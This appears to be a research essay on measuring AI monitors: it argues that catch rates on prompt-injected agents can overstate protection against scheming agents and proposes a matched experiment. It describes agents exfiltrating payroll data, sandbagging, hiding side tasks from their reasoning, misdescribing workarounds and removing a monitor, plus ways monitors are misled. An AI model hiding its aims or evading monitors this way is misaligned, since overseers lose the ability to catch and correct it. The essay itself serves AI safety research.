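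Intervention evaluations are the closest to the injected payroll case, because a piece of text changes what the agent does. But OpenAI's researchers tell the monitor that the agent received the text, even in control runs where it didn't, so the monitor can look for that text's influence. A company's monitor wouldn't have this help, because whoever monitors the office agent doesn't know in advance that Ferris's email contains an order.

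In several of the outcome-property evaluations, the agent is instructed to commit sabotage, and in one of these it works on a snapshot of OpenAI's code. The monitor doesn't see this instruction and has to look for credible signs of sabotage, so its task is closer to catching a schemer.

The researchers hope to learn about misbehaviour from evaluations of harmless behaviour, because misbehaviour becomes harder to study as models misbehave less often. They report correlations between the types of evaluation, which give this approach some support for current models. These correlations are evidence about whether an agent that is easy to read in one setting is also easy to read in another. They don't show that a monitor that is good at detecting injected instructions is also good at detecting hidden aims.

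Averaging over many evaluations can also hide a failure confined to a few of them. When the researchers trained a model not to write about three specific topics, including cheating on its tasks, monitorability dropped in only one of 13 evaluations. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that Astra's decline follows a similar pattern. Its monitorability stayed almost perfect in some tests and fell most where the reasoning could be used as evidence against the model. The commentary also notes that the result may partly depend on which tasks require written reasoning.

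### The metric

*Monitoring Monitorability* combines the catch rate (true-positive rate, TPR) with the true-negative rate (TNR), which is the share of harmless runs that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true-negative rate is zero.

The office monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4% has a true-negative rate of 96%, so its g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.96 = 0.768. This score is the same whether ten or a thousand of the 10,000 jobs are harmful, but the share of alarms that are correct rises from about 2% to 69%. Measures that depend on this share, such as the widely used F1 score, can make one agent look harder to monitor than another just because it misbehaves less often. The researchers chose g-mean² to avoid this problem.

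A developer choosing between monitors still needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because different combinations of the two can give the same score on this metric. A monitor that catches 60% of harmful runs and never raises a false alarm scores 0.6. A monitor that catches every harmful run but flags 40% of the harmless ones also scores 0.6, and it would send about 4,000 of the 10,000 jobs to a reviewer.

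Intervention evaluations need to adjust a monitor's catch rate because an agent may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose an agent chooses D in 25% of runs without the hint and in 85% of runs with it. The hint accounts for the rise of 60 percentage points, so it must have caused at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs. A monitor that attributes at least 71% of those answers to the hint has an adjusted catch rate of 100%. If it attributes only 60% to the hint, its adjusted catch rate is 60/71, or about 85%.

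This is a lenient standard. In the researchers' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, so the hint caused 94% of the D answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get full credit. The problem disappears if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint, and the researchers recommend tasks where it seldom does.

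The true-negative rate needs an adjustment too, because a monitor could do well on control runs but badly on hinted runs where the agent ignored the hint. The researchers calculate the rate separately for each group, multiply the two rates and take the square root. For process evaluations, the score is the catch rate alone. These evaluations have no reliable negatives, since an agent can use the right method and still make an arithmetic mistake.

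### What access to the reasoning adds

One experiment used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and varied which parts of the record it was given. Its scores were middling with only the tool calls, their results and the final answers. It did much better with only the reasoning, and generally did best with the full record. Longer reasoning also tended to make an agent easier to monitor.

Extra computing power helped a weak monitor more when it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped in many test settings, as long as the monitor could read the agent's reasoning while it answered. Hao and colleagues found that models seldom admitted what had influenced them when asked, so the reasoning behind an answer may be more useful than the answer itself.

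In the outcome-property evaluations, the catch rate was high except in a set of tasks with broken or missing tools, where the agent could misbehave by falsely claiming to have finished. Such a lie needs little planning, so the reasoning may contain no trace of it. Elsewhere, the researchers found that the apparent misses were mostly labelling errors. The monitors raised more false alarms than the researchers wanted, but the researchers had not calibrated the thresholds on ordinary traffic.

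All the monitors came from OpenAI, which may have made OpenAI's agents look easier to monitor than others. The comparison also leaves out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, whose developers share only summaries of the reasoning.

METR compared monitors with and without access to the reasoning of agents that had to complete a side task unnoticed while doing an ordinary one. Access raised the catch rate against GPT-5 from 52% to 80%, a gain of 28 percentage points. METR had originally reported a gain of more than 50 points, but corrected it in July 2026. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, access raised the catch rate only from 72% to 78%.

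METR suggests two possible explanations for the difference. It had GPT-5's raw reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, and monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions, which left less to gain from reading its reasoning.

That can't easily explain the whole difference. Without the reasoning, monitors missed 48% of GPT-5's successful side tasks, and access to the reasoning eliminated 58% of those misses. For Claude, it eliminated only 21% of a smaller number of misses. This doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because the remaining Claude cases may have been harder and the two agents' runs were not directly comparable. A fair test would give the same monitor the raw and summarised reasoning from the same runs.

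More information can also make a monitor worse. Exame reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. With the action log alone it missed 19% of the violations, and with the full reasoning as well it missed 51%. Put next to METR's figures, the effect of adding the reasoning looks like this:

| Agent | Catch rate without the reasoning | Catch rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (METR) | 52% | 80% |
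| Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries only (METR) | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra, monitored by GPT-6.2 Astra (AISI) | 81% | 49% |

OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of runs in AISI's comparison or the reason for the decline. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

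A convincing excuse could also explain the result. In the scheming payroll case, a monitor that sees only the actions sees a payroll file going to an outsider for no apparent reason. A full-context monitor also sees the agent's excuse and may accept it. An injected agent's reasoning is more likely to contain the order from Ferris's email and make its actions look more suspicious. If so, access to the reasoning could raise the catch rate for injected agents and lower it for schemers.

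But even an excuse can contain clues. Exame describes work by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model never mentions it. A good monitor might flag the pretext about contract staff because two invoices shouldn't require everybody's salary. So *b*, the catch rate on runs without a stated aim, doesn't have to be low, but a high *b* depends on the monitor checking whether the explanation makes sense.

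### When actions are enough

If monitors catch nearly all harmful actions without reading the reasoning, it hardly matters whether the agent states its aim. In METR's figures, the monitor catches 52% of runs without the reasoning. If reasoning with no stated aim neither helps nor misleads the monitor, it would still catch 52% of those runs. Then, even if it caught every run with a stated aim, *a* − *b* would be roughly 48 points at most, compared with the 65 assumed in the worked example.

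That example used invented statement rates of 90% for injected agents and 20% for schemers. With those rates, the test would then overstate the catch rate for schemers by at most 33.6 points instead of 45.5. If an action monitor caught 95% of harmful runs of both kinds, the test would overstate it by at most 3.5 points.

This holds only if reading the reasoning never makes the monitor worse, which AISI's result calls into question. A developer could avoid the problem by running an action-only monitor alongside the full-context one and raising an alarm when either flags the run. If each monitor has a false-positive rate of 4%, together they could flag up to 8% of harmless runs. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests studying how much the mistakes differ between monitors given different information, since combining monitors is most useful when they make different mistakes.

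According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, action-only monitors worked better on Astra than on earlier models. But OpenAI, quoted in The Stack, also reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The better evidence from actions evidently didn't make up for what was missing from the reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi says that monitors with access to both actions and reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape by the later GPT-6.2 models.

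Sandbagging and other ambiguous behaviour remain harder to catch from actions. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) found that about 77% of the cheating in their dataset could be detected from actions alone, and that good overall accuracy hid how easily innocent-looking reasoning misled a monitor on the rest. To measure how much reading the reasoning helps, developers should therefore report the catch rate separately for the runs that an action-only monitor misses.

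Action monitoring also depends on a record that the agent can't alter, because a log it could edit would be no more reliable than the agent's own account. In the October case, an agent removed a monitor from a program it was editing. Rein observes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning traces, but argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display this evidence as critical to security.

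A high catch rate from actions alone can be misleading if the tests used injected agents. The monitor may raise the alarm because of the planted line in the tool results, without assessing whether the payroll file should leave the company. With a schemer there is no planted line, so the monitor would have to assess the transfer itself.

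## How the choice of test attacks sets the measured catch rate

A monitor's catch rate is an average over the harmful runs the tester used. If nearly all the agents in those runs stated their aim, the average mainly reflects how well the monitor recognises a stated aim, and it will fall when the monitor meets agents that don't state theirs. The earlier formula gives the size of the drop and the conditions under which the rate would instead stay the same or rise.

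### The size of the gap

The formula splits harmful runs into those where the agent states its aim (a share *s*, of which the monitor catches *a*) and the rest (of which it catches *b*). It is easier to compare two kinds of agent if we rearrange it:

catch rate = *b* + *s* × (*a* − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are the same for injected agents and schemers, *b* cancels out when we subtract one catch rate from the other:

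gap = (*s* for injected agents − *s* for schemers) × (*a* − *b*)

The earlier example assumed that 90% of injected agents state their aim and that the monitor catches 30% of silent agents. Both figures probably favoured the argument, given the evidence on hijacked agents and on action monitoring. A less favourable example, also with invented numbers, assumes that 80% of injected agents and 20% of schemers state their aim, and that the monitor catches 95% of agents that do and 40% of those that don't. The monitor then catches 84% of injected agents and 51% of schemers, a gap of 33 percentage points. A schemer is about three times as likely as an injected agent to get through (49% against 16%).

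Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Assumption | Injected agents caught | Schemers caught | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 84% | 51% | 33 |
| The monitor catches 95% of silent agents too | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 30% of injected agents and 70% of schemers state their aim | 56.5% | 78.5% | −22 |
| The monitor catches 70% of silent injected agents, but still 40% of silent schemers | 90% | 51% | 39 |
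| The monitor catches only 50% of schemers that state their aim | 84% | 42% | 42 |

A strong action monitor closes the gap, but the table assumes a 95% catch rate, and METR's rate for GPT-5 without the reasoning was only 52%.

A test on injected agents would instead understate the protection against scheming if most hijacked agents act without writing down their reasoning and most schemers write down their aims. There is some evidence for this pattern. GPT-5 clicked a planted button with no reasoning on record, while nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have written down what they were after.

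The monitor may also catch silent injected agents more easily than silent schemers. Someone who plants a line in an email usually doesn't know what job the agent will be doing, so the planted task tends to have little to do with the user's. A schemer knows its job and can wait for an opportunity that fits. For example, sending a payroll file looks odd while the agent is filing invoices, but much less odd while it is preparing the payroll.

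A monitor may not treat a stated aim as a reason for alarm, and this too can vary with the kind of misbehaviour. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag and evade detection, the specialised monitor caught nearly all the wrong answers from the reasoning alone, so the reasoning must have contained the evidence. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught close to none, although it had the full record apart from the instruction to sandbag. A developer who knew only how well that production monitor recognised a stated instruction from an email would have badly overestimated how well it recognised stated sandbagging.

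### No misses in 300 runs

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 injected agents in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the monitor misses at most about 1% of injected agents.

This calculation assumes the runs are independent. A tester might write 15 planted lines and run each 20 times. If the monitor tends to catch either all or none of the runs with a given line, the test is closer to 15 observations than 300, and the same confidence level allows a miss rate of up to 18%. The attacks also have to resemble those the monitor will face later. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) found that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how testers create and refine their attacks.

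The calculation gives no upper bound on the miss rate for schemers, however many injected agents the tester adds, because the sample contains no schemers. A monitor could catch every injected agent in a million runs and still miss half of all schemers.

The test can still provide some indirect evidence about schemers if the tester records which agents stated their aim. Suppose 60 of the 300 didn't state their aim, and the monitor caught all 60. Then, with 95% confidence, it catches at least 95% of silent injected agents. If only three agents had been silent, the same calculation would give a lower bound of just 37%, so the same perfect score on all 300 could deserve much less trust.

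Even the result from 60 silent agents applies to schemers only if the monitor based its verdicts on the file transfer, not on the line in Ferris's email.

### Monitors that react to the planted line

Some monitors seem to react to the planted text rather than to what the agent does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors transfer between prompt injections based on AgentDojo and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless individually. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, and a single Gemma model wrote the agent's part.

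A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent behind the tasks had an AUROC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but only 0.52 on injections, barely better than guessing. A monitor that read the same conversation but judged the agent's current action scored 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.99 on injections.

The harmless runs probably explain the collapse. In the injection part of the benchmark, the agent also reads a planted instruction in harmless runs, but refuses it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that reacts to the planted text will flag these runs as well as the hijacks. Even at its strictest threshold, the monitor that judged intent flagged 63% of the harmless runs. If those runs had contained no planted text, the monitor would probably have had an excellent score, and its developer could have mistaken it for a good detector of hijacked agents.

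Asking a monitor to judge actions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Pramod and colleagues also built decomposition runs in which the agent refuses just when it would otherwise have done something harmful. On most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these runs.

Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor's job is to catch an agent doing something dangerous, wherever the danger came from. If they are right, *b* should be about as high for schemers as for injected agents when the monitor judges actions. Their results support this for two attacks in which somebody else's request appears in the transcript. They did not test agents with aims of their own, whose transcripts contain no such request. A monitor could do well on both attacks by checking whether the agent is carrying out a harmful request, but that check would miss the payroll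 agent that has an aim of its own.

### Instructed saboteurs as stand-ins

Agents instructed to sabotage seem to be a better substitute for schemers, because they have a secret to keep. OpenAI also withholds the secret instruction from the monitor, so the monitor can't find the agent's aim in the prompt, whereas it could find Ferris's line in the mailbox.

However, the agent has read that order and can repeat it. Models often begin by restating their instructions, as GPT-5.5 did when it discussed the order to alternate capital and small letters. A saboteur that does this states its aim for the same reason an injected agent does, because it is working from an aim that someone else put into words. An agent that picked up its aim in training was never given it in words, and might pursue it for a long time without ever describing it. In this respect, an instructed saboteur is more like an injected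 agent than like a schemer.

Testers usually tell saboteurs to hide their aim, while attackers usually don't tell injected agents to do so. An order to hide gives the saboteur a reason to leave its aim out of its reasoning. This makes it more like a schemer if the model can obey the order, but one experiment suggests that some models can't.

In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) gave an open model, gpt-oss-20b, more control over its reasoning. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite the model's reasoning on 15,000 maths problems in the voices of different personas, then trained the model on the rewritten versions, none of which involved evading a monitor. They then gave the original model and the trained one secret side tasks, such as a coding job to do alongside a maths problem. A monitor saw the main task and the reasoning,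 and judged whether the reasoning contained evidence of a side task.

| Model | Told to hide the side task? | Score (g-mean²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.94 |
| Trained on personas | No | 0.68 |
| Trained on personas | Yes | 0.22 |

The researchers set the monitor's threshold to flag about 5% of harmless runs. If it actually flagged that share, the scores correspond to catch rates of roughly 99%, 72% and 23%. Telling the original model to hide the side task changed its score relatively little.

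With a model like the original, then, ordering a saboteur to hide its aim does not make it a good imitation of a schemer. Its reasoning reveals the aim almost every time, so a developer learns little more about scheming from a high catch rate on this test than from one on injected agents. The reply is much stronger for models that can control their reasoning, which now include Astra. The same type of test can therefore be a poor guide to scheming in one model and a fairly good guide in another.

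In the middle row of the table, the trained model left the side task out of its reasoning fairly often, even though nobody had told it to. Training on the personas had changed how it wrote, and leaving out side tasks seems to have been a side effect. An agent's silence about a side task in a test is therefore weak evidence that it was trying to hide anything.

The effect also depended on the wording of the tester's prompt. When Yong and colleagues told the trained model to write out any hidden objective or outside influence, its scores generally rose. On one set of questions where a cue could sway the answer, the scores recovered to about the original model's level, and on another they went above it. A tester whose prompt encourages explicit reasoning will measure a higher catch rate, but a schemer would have no reason to comply.

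The measured accuracy of lie detectors that probe a model's internal activations can depend heavily on whether the model was told to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models. Some of the deceptive answers in the test came from models given an added instruction to deceive, and others arose without one. When the researchers separated the two groups, the detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception.

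A difference in statement rates can't explain this result, because probes don't read statements. The probes may have partly detected the effect of telling the model to deceive. If so, instructed misbehaviour may be easier to detect for reasons unrelated to the written reasoning, and the same could be true of a saboteur's actions. The detectors' overall scores did not show that the detectors were close to guessing on the kind of deception that most resembles scheming.

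### Astra's results in different test environments

Astra's shorter and more often empty traces account for most of its lower average monitorability in tests where OpenAI did not push it to evade monitoring. To see what else differed from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared traces of similar length in each test environment, leaving out empty ones at the short end:

| Test environment | Astra compared with Sol, short traces | Astra compared with Sol, long traces |
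|---|---|---|
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | No worse | Gap largely closes |
| SHADE-Arena | Slightly worse | Gap largely closes |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | Worse | Gap largely closes |
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Worse | Still worse |
| Destructive Actions | Worse | Still worse |

These results may mean that Astra reasons less openly when it has something to hide, since SHADE-Arena, the impossible coding tasks and the destructive actions all involve behaviour that a developer would object to. Astra may instead write less when a task needs little reasoning, which leaves less evidence. OpenAI leans towards the second explanation, and describes a reduced propensity and a reduced need to put reasoning into words. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues said it was unclear how much of the success of CoT monitoring came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from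 habit.

The gap closes in long traces, which seems to favour OpenAI's reading but can't rule out the other one. An agent may shorten its reasoning to hide something, and comparing only traces of equal length would then remove the effect that the comparison is meant to detect.

An experiment can separate the two effects by varying one and keeping the other fixed. The honeypot test kept the attack fixed and added a reason to hide, and the reasoning shrank. Yong and colleagues kept the side task secret throughout and varied how much reasoning it needed. On physics questions that the model could answer without written reasoning, their trained model scored 0.16 below the original when neither had orders to hide. On questions that needed written reasoning, the gap was only 0.07. Both effects therefore seem real, at least in the settings where researchers isolated them.

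The results from individual environments are mixed too. In the Patient Opinion tests, OpenAI adds a cue that shifts Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning leaves out the cue and gives what looks like an independent justification. Astra acknowledges the cue in its replies more often than Sol does, so the omission is probably not an attempt at concealment. An agent trying to hide the cue's influence would be unlikely to mention it to the user.

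In the impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modularisation, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate but fits an increase in motivated reasoning. Destructive Actions is the case that best fits hiding, since the behaviour is objectionable and the gap persists in long traces. But OpenAI describes the reasoning there the same way as for Patient Opinion, so a habit of supplying independent-looking reasons could explain both.

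Astra's reduced need for reasoning probably explains more of the average decline than hiding does, because so much of the decline comes from short and empty traces in very different environments. Both explanations predict a low statement rate for a simple scheme such as the payroll email. But if Astra writes little mainly because it needs little reasoning, its traces should reveal more as schemes get harder, whereas if it is mainly hiding, it might keep harder schemes hidden for as long as it can.

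Yong and colleagues found that longer tasks, like harder ones, offer some protection. They trained a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, in the same way and tested it in SHADE-Arena, which uses multi-step tasks. When the model wasn't told to hide, its successful side tasks were almost perfectly monitorable in long runs but less so in short ones, so a test with only long runs would have missed the problem. In one short run, the model set up a filter that secretly deleted emails, but its visible reasoning dealt only with the main task, whereas the original model discussed the filter openly.

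Scores for monitors that read only actions also depend on details of the test. In one SHADE-Arena task, Astra and Sol both smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Action-only monitoring scored higher on Astra because Astra usually chose a more conspicuous hiding place. OpenAI notes that Astra's intention to conceal was no weaker than Sol's. The score might be lower for an agent that hid the figures more carefully.

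*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) concludes from such problems that a monitor's success at spotting a cue, a theorem or a property of the result doesn't show that it can detect information an agent strategically omits or makes up in another setting. Several available evaluations also put many models very near the top or bottom of the scale, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### A matched experiment

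A better validation would keep the harmful act the same and change only where the aim comes from. The office agent could email the same payroll file to Ferris in four versions:

| Version | Source of the aim |
|---|---|
| Planted | A line in Ferris's email |
| Instructed | A private order in the prompt, which the monitor doesn't see |
| Instructed to hide | The same order, plus an order to keep it out of the reasoning |
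| Trained in | Earlier training that rewarded the agent for getting salary data to Ferris |

Comparing the planted and instructed versions would show how much easier a hijack is to catch because its source is visible. The version with an order to hide would show how much the agent can conceal when asked, and the trained-in version would show what happens when the agent has no sentence stating the aim to repeat. The tester should also run a planted version with an order to hide, because otherwise the effect of planting the aim rather than instructing it could be confused with the effect of secrecy.

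The monitor should score each planted run twice, once with Ferris's line in the record and once without it. If the catch rate falls without the line, the monitor was relying on evidence that a scheming agent would never leave. The harmless runs should include some in which the agent reads the line and ignores it, and some in which Ferris really is the accountant and the manager has approved the transfer. If the monitor flags either kind, it is responding to something other than harm.

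For each version, the tester would then report how often the agent stated its aim, along with the catch rates for stated and unstated aims. Someone other than the monitor has to decide whether the agent stated its aim. Otherwise, a monitor that missed a statement would also classify the aim as unstated, which would inflate its catch rate on stated aims.

The tester would also need many more hijacked runs to measure the catch rate on silent agents, those that don't state their aim, than to measure a single overall score. With 300 runs per version, the statement rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. But if 80% of injected agents state their aim, only 60 of the 300 runs have a silent agent, and a catch rate of 40% on those would be uncertain by about 12 points either way.

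Evaluations should report each catch rate with and without the monitor's access to the reasoning. Howe (2025) shows why this matters for aims that come from training in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, which used reinforcement learning to train models towards objectives that conflicted with rules they received later. The models produced plausible justifications for breaking the rules and played down the harm. Seeing this reasoning could lead a monitor to approve a violation that it correctly flagged when it saw only the final answer. An overall catch rate for a full-context monitor would hide this effect, as would a test on injected agents if their reasoning mostly makes them look more suspicious.

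Existing studies cover parts of this design. Yong and colleagues varied the instruction to hide and the agent's control over its reasoning, but the side task always came from an instruction. Pramod and colleagues varied the source of the danger, but compared only two kinds of text. The lie-detector results cover both instructed and spontaneous misbehaviour, but they are for a probe rather than a monitor that reads reasoning.

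Test attacks that rely on a trained-in aim are the hardest to get right, because an agent with a hidden aim may still reveal it in its reasoning. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models that researchers trained to conceal some behaviour. One kind adapts its answers to a hidden belief that the user is female. All of them denied the behaviour when asked, but reasoned about it explicitly in their chain of thought. A CoT monitor would probably catch such models easily, and its developer might conclude that aims from training pose no special problem.

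Researchers could train the models to hide their aim more thoroughly, but that makes it harder to check that the aim is still there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about false beliefs. If a model never reveals the belief in anything it does, researchers can't tell whether the training worked. The paper suggests using beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice. The payroll case would meet this condition, since the agent either sends the file or doesn't. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) found that, in at least some artificial settings, training can give a model a hidden objective that determines its output without leaving a trace there.

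Tests on models with trained-in goals are already practical for other kinds of detector. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes to judge whether models were falsely denying a hidden goal, and reached AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of eight models. For one model, the probes caught 94% of the false denials it made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those it made to free users, at a 2% false-positive rate in both cases. The catch rate depended on which customers the testers had the model talk to, even though the model and its goal were the same.

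An agent could also behave differently because it recognises the experiment. OpenAI tested one form of this by asking Astra to be more or less monitorable while it cheated on impossible coding tasks. Astra became harder to catch when asked to, but couldn't make itself easier to catch. A schemer would need that second ability to inflate its monitor's score, so Astra doesn't seem able to do this yet, at least on those tasks.

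No version of the experiment would show how often a natural schemer states its aim. In the trained-in version, the researchers largely set that rate themselves when they decide how much concealment to train. But they can measure how well the monitor does when such an agent states its aim and when it doesn't, and a developer could then report both figures instead of one average. With the invented numbers, the monitor would catch 95% of schemers that state their aim and 40% of those that don't. If real schemers are no harder to catch than the trained ones, the overall rate lies between these figures, and the lower one is the figure to plan with.
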